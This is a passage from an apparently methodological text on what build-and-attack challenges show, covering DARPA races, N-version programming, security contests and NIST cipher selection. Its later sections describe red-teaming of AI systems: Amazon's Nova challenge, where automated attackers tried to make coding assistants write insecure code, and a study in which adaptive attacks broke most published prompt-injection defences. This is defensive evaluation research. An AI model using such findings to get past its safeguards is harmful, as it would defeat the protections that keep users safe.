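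## What many attempts at one specification show

A ranking uses only a small part of the evidence that a build challenge produces. Because every team works from the same specification, organisers can also learn whether anyone can do the task, which designs handle it, where teams read the specification differently, and whether different systems fail on the same cases. A challenge to attack one supplied system provides little evidence on these questions.

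### Three races for driverless vehicles

In 2004, 2005 and 2007 DARPA held races for vehicles that had to drive themselves without remote control.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets on a closed former air base |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles chosen for the final | 15, of which two withdrew | 23 | 11 |
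| Finishers | None | Five, four of them within the ten-hour limit | Six |

DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) gives a cause of failure for each vehicle in the first race. Four never got clear of the start area. One had locked brakes, one circled the wrong way and two hit walls. Further on, one got tangled in wire, one kept backing away from bushes, and one stopped on a steep hill because it didn't apply enough throttle. The best vehicle went 7.4 miles before it left the road on a mountain switchback and got stuck. The failures were too varied for any single missing component to explain.

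Nobody won the $1 million prize. Nineteen months later, with the prize doubled, Stanford's vehicle finished a similar course in 6 hours and 53 minutes, so the earlier result hadn't shown that the task was impossible.

The finishers in 2005 included a modified Volkswagen and a very large truck. DARPA (2006) judged that every vehicle in the race was mechanically capable of finishing, and that the contest had mostly been about software. That conclusion helps anyone deciding what to work on next. The finishing order is weaker evidence about particular designs, because it also reflects the teams' money, skill and testing. Stanford's team had about 50 people and had driven its vehicle autonomously for many hundreds of miles. The vehicles in second and third place both came from Pittsburgh's Red Team.

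### What finishing the course established

DARPA concluded from the 2005 race that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at distances and speeds useful to the military, but that operating safely in all environments "remains a challenge". The course had no city traffic or pedestrians, and staff followed each vehicle with an emergency stop control and halted it when they saw danger developing.

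The finishers' record also makes the technology look more reliable than it was, because it includes only runs without a fatal fault. Those five vehicles drove 660 miles in total. The whole field of 23 drove about 1,112 miles, and 18 vehicles didn't finish, which is about one abandoned run for every 62 miles.

The 2007 race added traffic. According to DARPA, the vehicles had to merge, park and take turns at junctions among 30 cars fitted with safety cages and driven by professionals. Only three of the six finishers completed the course without human intervention.

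*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) lists two collisions and five close calls between robots during the race. In at least one of the close calls, officials stopped a vehicle in time to prevent a crash. MIT's vehicle, Talos, was involved in five of the seven incidents, although the list came partly from vehicle logs, and MIT's engineers could search their own most easily.

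Talos's software classified objects as static or moving. Parked objects sometimes appeared to move as Talos's viewpoint changed, so its engineers set the software to treat an object as moving only if its speed was at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). A slow-moving car could therefore be classified as static. In one of the collisions, Talos tried to pass between a fence and another robot, which it treated as static but which was slowly driving towards it.

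The threshold was a reasonable response to false alarms, and a test with only parked cars and normal traffic might never have exposed its drawback. Fletcher and colleagues attribute the collision between Talos and Cornell's vehicle to assumptions in both designs. Both vehicles went on to finish the race. Organisers who run entries together can find failures like this collision, which tests of each vehicle alone would miss.

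This evidence falls far short of supporting a safety claim for public roads. If a regulator wanted evidence of fewer than one serious crash per million miles, a vehicle would need to drive about three million representative miles without a serious crash. The six finishers in 2007 drove about 360 miles in total, on a course where officials could stop the vehicles by radio.

Feasibility evidence is more useful to someone deciding whether to fund further development. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021) describes DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems had to find and patch software flaws in a specially built network. The US defence department then gave the winning team $8 million to turn its system into a product, and in 2020 awarded a $45 million contract to deploy it. The contest showed that the approach was worth that money, but the team then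 had to build something the department could use.

### Finding unclear requirements

When several teams build from the same specification, they also test the specification. Suppose the email company's requirement forbids an agent from forwarding "any part" of a confidential message, and half the submitted agents send customers one-sentence summaries of such messages while the other half refuse. The company learns that it hasn't decided whether a summary counts as part of a message. In a find-failures challenge, the same ambiguity would probably come to light in an argument over one participant's report.

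John Knight and Nancy Leveson deliberately used earlier attempts at a specification to improve it. They took the specification for their programming experiment from a project in which three versions of the program had exposed unexpected ambiguities, and they rewrote it before giving it to their own programmers. The programmers could ask questions only by email, and when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

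This method finds a problem only when teams interpret the text differently. If every team makes the same wrong assumption, their systems will agree with one another.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming depends on agreement between separately built systems. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. When Knight and Leveson (1986) published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Airbus was already using two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. If the programs' outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures.

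The case for such systems depends on how often versions fail together. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 1,000 runs. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same run with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million runs

If the second version instead fails in half of the cases where the first fails, both fail together once in 2,000 runs. That is 500 times as often as if their failures were independent, although each version's own failure rate is unchanged.

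Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students knew that the versions had to be independent and were told not to discuss the work with one another. They received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the acceptance test wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

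The researchers ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million. A version failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

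| Number of versions that failed on the same case | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the versions had failed independently, about 127 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates. Three or more versions failed together on 704 cases, when less than one would be expected. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

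Some pairs of versions failed together far more often than the totals suggest. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

### Why separate teams make linked mistakes

The programmers hadn't copied from one another. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson examined in their preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart. More than one programmer, for example, forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically sound, but it gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer worked with limited precision.

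If some inputs are harder than others, independent work is enough to produce joint failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x, and let p be the average of θ(x) over all inputs. For two teams that never communicate, the probability that both programs fail on a random input is

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose one input in 100 makes 10% of programs fail and the other 99 cause no failures. A program then fails once in 1,000 runs on average, but two programs fail together once in 10,000 runs, 100 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

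Programs can fail together even when their faults are different. Knight and Leveson were puzzled to find versions failing together because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code. They and a colleague examined this problem in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990). A reviewer who compares two programs and finds no shared mistake therefore can't conclude that they will fail separately.

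Voting still reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 18. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, put the average rate at 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions voting. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one in a million, so the actual rate was more than 30 times higher. An assurance case could cite the measured improvement, but multiplying the individual failure rates together would make the system look far safer than it was.

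### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had lower failure rates than those in any UCLA experiment for which rates had been published.

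The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures were insufficient for such software and said they had never claimed otherwise. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 cases only checked that a program was fit to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson added that, in a separate study of eight programs, extensive testing had been unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. This is plausible, since people who write tests can overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

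Another objection was that a six-page specification gave the programmers little room for different designs. A later UCLA project used a 64-page specification, and its researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that their specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm open, whereas the longer one prescribed much of the design. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test whether failures coincide, and that the UCLA project hadn't published a test for coincident failures.

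The reply is convincing on the narrow point that the students' programs did not fail independently, whatever their development process lacked. Anyone who assumes independence for another set of programs needs evidence for it. The critics could still be right that a better process would reduce joint failures, but they hadn't shown it with a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson cite a NASA-led study of 20 versions, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the one problem they had tested, for which students wrote small programs. Years later Lyu, writing with Cai and Vouk in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described the correlation of faults as a matter of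 debate.

The question has become practical again because language models can now produce extra versions with little effort. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generating many programs from one specification. Versions from a single model may well share more misconceptions than programs by 27 students, so we can't assume the old measurements apply to them.

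### Using one entry to check another

The email company might want to deploy the winner of its build challenge and have the runner-up inspect outgoing mail. If each agent misses one confidential message in 1,000, one in a million would get past both only if their misses were independent.

The contest provides some data on whether the agents fail independently, because they all faced the same hidden mailboxes. Suppose those contained 1,000 confidential messages, and the winner and runner-up each missed exactly one. If both missed the same message, that would be strong evidence against independence, because independent agents would do so only once in 1,000 times. If they missed different messages, the company would learn very little, because that would happen half the time even if the runner-up missed half of everything the winner missed. Knight and Leveson ran a million cases, which let them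 measure joint failures precisely. Organisers who want to support a claim about redundancy need a test on a similar scale, and they need to keep the result for every case, not just the totals.

### More entrants and less effort

Organisers must also decide how many teams to admit. A $100,000 prize is worth an average of $20,000 to each of five equally able teams but only $2,000 to each of 50, so teams in a larger contest have less reason to work hard. Economists had concluded from this that sponsors should keep contests small. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) argued that a larger field can still be better for the sponsor, because it produces more varied solutions and the sponsor needs only the best one.

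The outcome depends on how uncertain the problem is. Suppose effort alone would earn each entry 60 points in a field of five but only 55 in a field of 50, and luck and differences of approach spread the scores in a normal distribution around that average.

| | 5 entrants | 50 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Average entry | 60 | 55 |
| Best entry if scores have a standard deviation of 2 | 62.3 | 59.5 |
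| Best entry if scores have a standard deviation of 10 | 71.6 | 77.5 |

Adding competitors to a contest reduces the effort each one makes, but it also raises the chance of an exceptional entry. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) found both effects in data from 9,661 software contests. A larger field improved the best result when the problem was highly uncertain, because the chance of an exceptional entry outweighed the lost effort, but made it worse when the problem was more routine.

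Building a vehicle that could drive itself across a desert was a highly uncertain engineering problem in 2004, so DARPA had good reason to want many teams. It also paid only for success. Crawford and Wulkan explain that a prize shifts much of the risk of failure from the sponsor to the participants, which lets the sponsor set more ambitious goals.

### The fastest entry may not be the safest

This arrangement encourages participants to take risks. Suppose five teams race for a single prize, and each can build a cautious vehicle or a bold one. The cautious vehicle always finishes in seven and a half hours. The bold one finishes in six and a half hours 60% of the time and crashes otherwise. A team that crashes is no worse off than one that finishes second, since neither wins anything.

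If the other four teams are bold, a cautious team wins only when all four crash, which happens 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). If it is bold too, it wins about 20% of the time. The bold design gives a team a better chance whatever the others do, so all five build it. The race then almost certainly has a winner, and the sponsor owns a vehicle that completed its one run without a crash but crashes on 40% of its drives.

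One good run is enough to show that the task can be done. For assurance, the worst behaviour of the vehicle that goes into service matters more than the best run in the contest. Organisers can get better evidence about that behaviour by running each finalist many times and disqualifying vehicles that crash on any run. In 2007 DARPA judged vehicles on California's traffic rules as well as speed, but it converted dangerous behaviour into time penalties, so a fast enough vehicle could, at least in principle, make up for some dangerous driving.

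## Contests in which some participants build and others attack

A contest can have some participants build systems and others attack them, whereas nobody in DARPA's races was trying to make the vehicles crash. The entries show whether anyone can do the task, and the attackers may find failures that the organisers did not think to test for. In principle this combines the strengths of both designs, but the attackers have to divide their time among many systems, and the builders often repair their systems after the last attack.

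### Build It, Break It, Fix It

Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, describe three contests they ran in 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams. Each contest had three rounds of about two weeks.

In the first round, teams wrote software from a specification that included security goals. One contest asked for a tamper-proof log of visitors to an art gallery, another for a cash machine and the bank server it talks to, and the last for a database whose users control who may read or change their data. Teams could use any programming language. Automatic tests scored each program on correctness and on speed or similar measures, and a program had to pass every mandatory correctness test to advance.

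In the second round, attacking teams received the source code of all the qualifying programs. Most of these teams had also built one. To report a fault, a team had to submit a test that demonstrated it. The organisers' system ran the test on the target and on a reference program, and accepted the report only if the reference program passed and the target failed. Teams had to demonstrate security failures in other ways. In the log contest, for example, attackers received log files but not the password, and had to state what was in the files or alter them undetected.

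In the last round, builders saw the reports against their programs and could repair the faults. A builder's score was the sum of these points:

| Event | Points for the builder |
|---|---|
| Passing a mandatory correctness test | +50 |
| Passing an optional correctness test | +25 |
| Each performance test | 0 to +50 |
| A correctness fault found by attackers | −25 |
| A crash that violates memory safety | −50 |
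| Any other security failure | −100 |

For a performance test, a program with result v earned

50 × (worst − v) / (worst − best)

If the fastest program took two seconds and the slowest ten, a program that took four seconds earned 37.5 points. A builder lost as many points for one security failure as the fastest program earned on two performance tests.

Attackers earned the points that builders lost, but teams that found the same fault split them. Four teams that found the same security failure would get 25 points each, no more than one team would get for an ordinary fault that nobody else found. Parker and colleagues also limited the number of reports per target and showed each team the programs in a different random order, so that the attackers wouldn't all start with the same ones.

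### Counting faults instead of reports

Two bug reports that look different can come from the same fault. The organisers could not detect these duplicates automatically, so they gave builders a reason to identify them. If a single repair made several failing tests pass, the builder lost points only once. Judges checked that each repair corrected only one flaw, since a builder could otherwise fix several flaws at once and claim that all the reports had the same cause. Most of these checks took a minute or two.

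| | Log | Cash machine | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 24,796 | 3,701 | 3,749 |
| Reports accepted | 9,482 | 2,482 | 2,046 |
| Accepted reports covered by repairs | 2,252 | 966 | 926 |
| Repairs submitted | 375 | 166 | 320 |

Each repair covered about six reports in the first two contests and about three in the third. Counting reports would therefore have overstated the number of faults several times over. The prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran had no such check for multiple reports of the same fault.

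Many builders repaired nothing. Repairs covered about 24% of the accepted reports in the log contest, 39% in the cash-machine contest and 45% in the database contest. Teams with no chance of a prize had little reason to continue, and students taking the contest as part of an online course may already have had enough points to pass. Parker and colleagues offered prizes further down the ranking in the third contest, but found no sign that this increased participation in the repair round.

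A low score could therefore mean a bad program or a team that had stopped taking part. The missing repairs also affected the attackers' scores. Only a repair showed the organisers that two teams had found the same fault, so without one both teams kept full points. Parker and colleagues concluded that they couldn't treat points lost to attackers as a good measure of code quality, so they analysed whether attackers had demonstrated any security failure in a program.

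Repairs couldn't separate every kind of fault either. A team that revealed the contents of a secret log proved that the program had a weakness, but not which one. In the log and cash-machine contests, the organisers therefore accepted at most one breach of secrecy and one undetected alteration per program from each attacking team.

### Language, team size and code size

Teams that wrote in C or C++ did best before the attacks began, mostly because their programs were fast. On average, they scored 113 points more than teams using other statically typed languages (those that check data types before a program runs, such as Java) and 133 points more than teams using dynamically typed languages, such as Python.

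Programs written in C or C++ did worse under attack, and attackers demonstrated a security failure in 17 of the 21. After allowing for the contest and other factors, Parker and colleagues report that the odds of a known security failure were 11 times as high for these programs as for those in the other statically typed languages. Odds of 17 to 4 correspond to a probability of 81%, and odds 11 times lower correspond to about 28%, so the probability is closer to three times as high. The odds ratio is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to 50.

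The teams chose their own languages, so the contests can't show that language caused the difference. It probably did in the log contest, where all five C and C++ programs with known security failures had memory-safety crashes, which languages like Java largely prevent. But attackers also broke all seven C and C++ programs in the cash-machine contest, and none of those failures was a crash.

Larger building teams seemed to write more secure programs, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Among attackers, each additional team member was associated with about 1.2 more security failures found, and having built a qualifying program was associated with four more. This partly supports combining the two roles, since people who have just built a system should have a good idea of where others made mistakes. However, the builders may simply have been better programmers. The 34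 attacking teams that used fuzzers or other analysis tools had no measurable advantage, probably because most of the security failures came from poor design or misused cryptography, which these tools rarely detect.

Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in an earlier paper also called *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, analysed 116 teams that had worked on the log and the cash machine, and found that shorter programs scored better and were more secure. Neither relationship was statistically significant once data from the database contest were added. Parker and colleagues suggest that builders of a log or a cash machine could save code by using a good cryptographic library, whereas few libraries existed for the database's access rules. Advice based on many attempts at two specifications may therefore not apply to a third.

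### What the attackers missed

For *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (2020), Votipka, Fulton and colleagues spent six months examining 94 of the 142 programs from these contests and an earlier one. Attackers had submitted 866 exploits against the 94 programs. The researchers counted 182 distinct vulnerabilities, 42 of which came from their own review of the code.

By these figures, competitors exploited about 140 of the 182 known vulnerabilities, or 77%, with about six exploits for each. The percentage is a rough measure of how well the attackers searched, and it didn't require planting any faults. The true share is lower if the researchers also missed some vulnerabilities. Capture-recapture can't estimate how many both groups missed, because the researchers had read the competitors' exploits, so the two searches weren't independent.

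The attackers exploited some kinds of vulnerability much more often than others. They exploited 38 of the 39 simple programming mistakes, but only about 71% of the vulnerabilities caused by a team misunderstanding or overlooking a security requirement. For example, 26 programs used a fixed value where they needed an unpredictable one, and attackers exploited only 12 of them. A flaw can be easy to see but take days to exploit, and the rules rewarded only working exploits.

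These misunderstandings were also more common. About 78% of the programs had at least one, while only 21% had a simple mistake. A program that survives two weeks of attack has therefore been tested well for simple mistakes but less well for bad design. An attacker with several months could well exploit a flaw that a contestant noticed but gave up on.

Nobody submitted an exploit against 57 of the 142 programs. Some were probably secure, and others may have received little attention. Votipka and colleagues found that programs with more exploits also tended to have more vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of 0.70), which supports using exploits to compare programs. Part of that correlation is automatic, however, because most of the known vulnerabilities came from the exploits.

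### Years of attack on public ciphers

Cryptographers have run much longer contests of this kind. In 1997 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for designs for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 candidates in 1998, including Twofish, the cipher from Schneier's company. The designs were public, and the people who submitted them were among the most active attackers of rival designs. A group that included Schneier worked out an attack on one candidate, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999 and chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, in 2000.

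NIST paid no prize for a successful attack, but cryptographers who found one could publish it and perhaps eliminate a rival cipher. Schneier considered these incentives better than prize money. When the field was cut from 15 ciphers to five, cryptographers could concentrate on those that remained. They have continued to attack Rijndael. The best published attack on the full cipher with its shortest key is only about four times as fast as trying every key, so it would still take far too long to be practical.

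NIST started a similar process in 2016 for public-key cryptography that a quantum computer couldn't break, and accepted 69 candidates into the first round in 2017. One of them, SIKE, used a mathematical idea that cryptographers had known since 2011. In July 2022 NIST chose four other algorithms as its first standards and moved SIKE to a fourth round for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key from SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

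Their attack relied on a theorem from 1997. The weakness and an important part of the mathematics needed to exploit it had therefore both existed from the start, but nobody had connected them. More years of the attacks that people had already tried might not have exposed the weakness.

Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had also shown that he could break the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. NIST had taken 15 candidates into the third round in July 2020, after more than two years of public attack, and by August 2022 researchers had broken at least two of them, SIKE and Rainbow. That is 13%, although with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 40%. The candidates also relied on different mathematics, so this figure shouldn't be applied to any one of them.

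Survival in such a process supports the claim that many skilled people, with the full design and a strong professional reason to break it, have tried for a stated number of years without publishing a practical attack. That claim is far stronger than a two-week contest can support, but it doesn't prove the design secure or rule out attacks that somebody has found and kept secret. It also applies only to the published design. A programmer who implements the cipher badly can lose all the protection, as many teams in Build It, Break It, Fix It did when they used sound cryptographic methods incorrectly.

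NIST has prepared in case one of its choices also fails. It published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, and in March 2025 it selected another algorithm, HQC, as a backup for its main key-exchange algorithm. HQC relies on different mathematics, so a single discovery is less likely to break both, though separate designs can still share weaknesses. NIST expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027, more than a decade after the process began.

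### Amazon's Nova AI Challenge

In 2025 Amazon ran a contest in which five university teams built AI coding assistants and five others built programs that attacked them automatically (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). Each team received a grant of $250,000, and winners could earn up to $250,000 more, according to Czech Technical University's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

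The defending teams all started from the same language model, which Amazon had built for the contest so that attackers couldn't study a public copy. In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations of at most five prompts with every defender, for a total of 5,000 conversations across 25 pairings. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote insecure Python code or helped with a malicious request.

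An automatic code analyser checked for insecure code. If it found none, three security experts voted on whether the assistant had helped with something malicious. To keep the experts' work manageable, the organisers counted any code written in answer to a malicious request as a success for the attacker, even if the code was harmless. The analyser's findings varied in seriousness. The most frequent one in the third tournament was a resource leak, where a program fails to release a resource such as a file or connection after using it. At least one defending team had used the same analyser to train its assistant, so the team's score partly reflects how well the assistant had learned to write code the analyser would not flag.

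The scores discouraged two obvious tricks. An attacker could repeat one successful attack 200 times, so the organisers multiplied its success rate by a measure of how much its successful conversations differed in wording. A defender could refuse everything, so they also tested whether each assistant was still useful:

Defender's score = share of conversations defended × (usefulness / 100)⁴

Usefulness was 100 if the assistant did at least as well as the original model on harmless requests. The score depended on the fourth power of usefulness, so losing usefulness lowered it sharply. In the first tournament, one defender withstood 87.1% of attacks but scored only 27.1 because its usefulness had dropped to about 75. It finished behind an assistant that withstood just 50.3% of attacks but was as useful as the original model.

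The measure of variety compares wording, so an attacker could earn a high score by rephrasing one idea. Unlike the repair round in Build It, Break It, Fix It, this measure doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the attacks exploited.

The averages below are calculated from the results for the five defenders.

| Average over the five defenders | First tournament | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
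| Conversations defended | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Usefulness | 89.8 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| Score | 48.1 | 59.9 | 69.4 |

Scores rose a lot, but much of the gain came from assistants becoming useful again. Sahai and colleagues write that the defenders became consistently safer because they learned to resist attacks like those they had already seen. This is probably true of the old attacks, since simple attacks that worked in the first tournament often failed in the second. But the share of conversations defended barely changed between those tournaments because the attackers improved too. The organisers could have separated the two effects by running the first tournament's attackers against the third tournament's defenders.

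The number of conversations in which an assistant helped with a malicious request fell from 587 in the first tournament to 178 in the third. The later figure may be too low, because the experts saw only conversations in which the analyser had found no insecure code. Insecure code remained common, appearing in 967 conversations in the first tournament and 1,039 in the third.

An average over attackers can also hide a serious weakness. In the third tournament, the same attacker was the most successful against every defender.

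| Defender's final rank | Average success rate of the five attackers | Success rate of the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 44.5% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 83.5% |

The second-placed defender stopped almost every attack from three of the five attackers, but the strongest attacker succeeded in almost two-thirds of its conversations with that defender. Without that attacker in the contest, the defender would have come first, with an average attack success rate of 5%. The third-placed defender did best against the strongest attacker, even though 119 conversations counted against it because of failures other than insecure code or malicious help, apparently technical ones. A company that expects determined attackers should give more weight to the last column than to the average.

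Four attackers and four defenders reached the final in June 2025. Eight human experts also attacked the assistants there and judged how useful the assistants were. Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* lists PurpCorn-PLAN, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, as the winning defender and PurCL, from Purdue University, as the winning attacker. Sahai and colleagues publish scores for the three tournaments but not for the final, so outsiders can't tell how often the winning assistant failed there.

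Amazon repeated the contest in 2026 with assistants for web development. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* describes an opening event in February, six more tournament rounds from March to August, and a final in September. The rules in Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* schedule the announcement of the winners for October. Sahai and colleagues had recommended more rounds after seeing large swings in the 2025 rankings, and the change should make the results less dependent on one tournament.

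### Who moves last

The swings came partly from the order in which teams could respond to one another. After each tournament, defenders trained their assistants on the attacks that had succeeded. Very successful attackers therefore gave their opponents many examples to learn from, and the defenders that had done worst received the most. Sahai and colleagues noticed that this could also encourage teams to hold back their best techniques until the final. A defender might then do well in an early tournament only because attackers had not yet used those techniques.

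From the second tournament on, attackers had 200 unscored conversations with each defender before the scored ones. Teams couldn't change or retrain their programs by hand between the unscored and scored conversations, so only an attack program that adapted automatically could use what it had learned. The result applies to attackers who had prepared for earlier versions of the assistants and had brief access to the current ones. By contrast, people can study a released assistant for as long as they like and design an attack for that version.

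*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) examined 12 published defences meant to stop people from misusing language models or hijacking them through prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

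The original authors had mostly tested their defences against fixed collections of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence. This wasn't necessarily careless, but it meant that the defender moved last, because the attacks existed before the defence did. Nasr and colleagues reversed the order, as a real attacker can.

They gave the attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their results therefore don't show that an ordinary criminal would succeed as often. They also tested each defence alone, while a company might combine several. The success rates for different defences aren't comparable because the tests differed. Even so, an owner who has only the defence author's figure knows very little about how the defence would perform against somebody who has studied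 it.

In Build It, Break It, Fix It, attackers had the advantage in the second round because the programs were frozen and the source code was open. The builders then repaired their programs, and the contest ended without anyone attacking the repaired versions. The contest therefore provides no evidence about whether the repairs were complete or introduced new faults. The builders of one database program from the contests made an incomplete repair. They had written the same access checks in four places, and when they discovered an error in one, they didn't correct the other three.

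The rule that each repair must correct only one flaw may have made this worse. The rule is needed to count faults, but Parker and colleagues saw teams make several narrow repairs where the judges would have accepted a general one. A company that intends to use the program would usually prefer the general repair and then want someone to attack the repaired program.

### How the attackers divide their time

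Suppose the email company holds a contest of this kind. Twenty teams build agents that must never forward confidential messages, and attackers then spend a total of 900 hours on them. If the attackers divide their time equally, they spend 45 hours on each agent, whereas they would have spent all 900 on a single supplied agent.

Attacking teams probably wouldn't divide their time equally among the programs. Suppose a weak program in Build It, Break It, Fix It has an obvious security failure that takes half an hour to demonstrate, and ten teams report it. Under the contest's scoring, they share 100 points, so each earns 10, or 20 points an hour. If a strong program takes 20 hours of work for a 50% chance of earning 100 points alone, the expected return is only 2.5 points an hour. The obvious failure still yields eight times as many points an hour, even though sharing has cut its reward by 90%.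 The limit on reports eventually pushes teams towards other targets, but two weeks may not leave enough time for the hard ones.

Amazon avoided this problem by making every attacker face every defender the same number of times. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that an assistant that fails half the time is tested in as many conversations as the best one. Each defender in a tournament faced 1,000 conversations. Even if every attack had failed, Amazon would have had evidence about only five attack programs and little basis for claiming that the defender could resist a sixth.

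NIST's approach of narrowing the field uses the attackers' time better than dividing it equally among all the entries. The email company could spend 300 of its 900 hours attacking all 20 agents, at 15 hours each, and keep the best four. It could spend another 300 hours on those four, at 75 hours each, then let the builders of the best one repair it and spend the last 300 hours on the repaired agent. The company would still learn from all 20 attempts, and the winner would have received 390 hours of attack instead of the 45 it would get from an equal split.

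Only the last 300 hours would count as direct evidence about the repaired agent, and only if the company then deployed it unchanged. If the attackers found another leak in those hours, the company would have to repair the agent again and pay for more attacks on the new version. It should therefore keep some of the budget back so that attackers can test the agent after its final repair.

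## How challenge results enter an assurance case

After the last round of attacks, the email company has a log and perhaps a score. It must then explain in an assurance case why these justify switching the agent on. The company's figures in this section are invented.

### The claims about the email agent

The top claim is that version 3 of the agent is safe enough to work in the sales department's mailboxes for the next three months. The company accepts this claim if five smaller claims hold.

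| Subject | Sub-claim |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mail | Fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary requests makes the agent forward confidential material |
| Hostile mail | Fewer than one skilled outsider in ten could make it do so in 40 hours of work |
| Checking | The program that looks for leaks in the tests recognises at least 80% of them |
| Deployment | The agent runs with the same model, tools, filters and settings as in the tests |
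| Response | If the agent leaks, staff notice and switch it off within an hour |

The department makes about 1,300 requests in three months. At one leak per 10,000 requests, the chance of at least one leak in that time is about 12%. No contest can determine whether the company should accept that risk. The assurance case also has to list the risks it doesn't cover, such as a dishonest employee who copies the messages by hand.

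Suppose the only evidence is that the agent won a build challenge, handling 920 of 1,000 hidden requests and leaking on none. If the hidden requests resemble the department's own, this result supports a leak rate below about 0.3%. That limit is 30 times the rate in the claim and would allow about four leaks in three months.

The hidden requests included 50 prompt injections, and the agent resisted them all. But these were fixed attacks, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would handle an outsider who studies it. The score also provides no evidence about the checking program or the staff's response, and the agent ran on the organisers' computers with their settings. With this evidence alone, the company could defend only a much smaller claim, such as that the agent is good enough for a trial on internal mail in which a person approves every message it sends.

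Suppose instead that the company has only a find-failures result. The company supplied version 3 itself, and 30 participants attacked it for 900 hours without causing a leak. Eight of them had broken similar agents before, and each of the eight worked for at least 40 hours.

Here it makes sense to count attackers rather than attempts, because one person's attempts depend on one another. If a fraction q of skilled people could succeed within 40 hours, all eight would fail with probability (1 − q)⁸. That probability falls to 5% when q is 31%, so eight failures are compatible with almost one in three skilled outsiders being able to succeed. To support the claim that fewer than one in ten could succeed, at the same 5% level, the company needs 29 skilled people to try and all fail.

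None of the participants used attachments, so the company must either test the agent with them or stop it from opening them. The contest also provides almost no evidence about ordinary mail. The evidence for the deployment claim is better than before because the participants attacked the company's own version, but this holds only if the copy they attacked matches the one the company will deploy.

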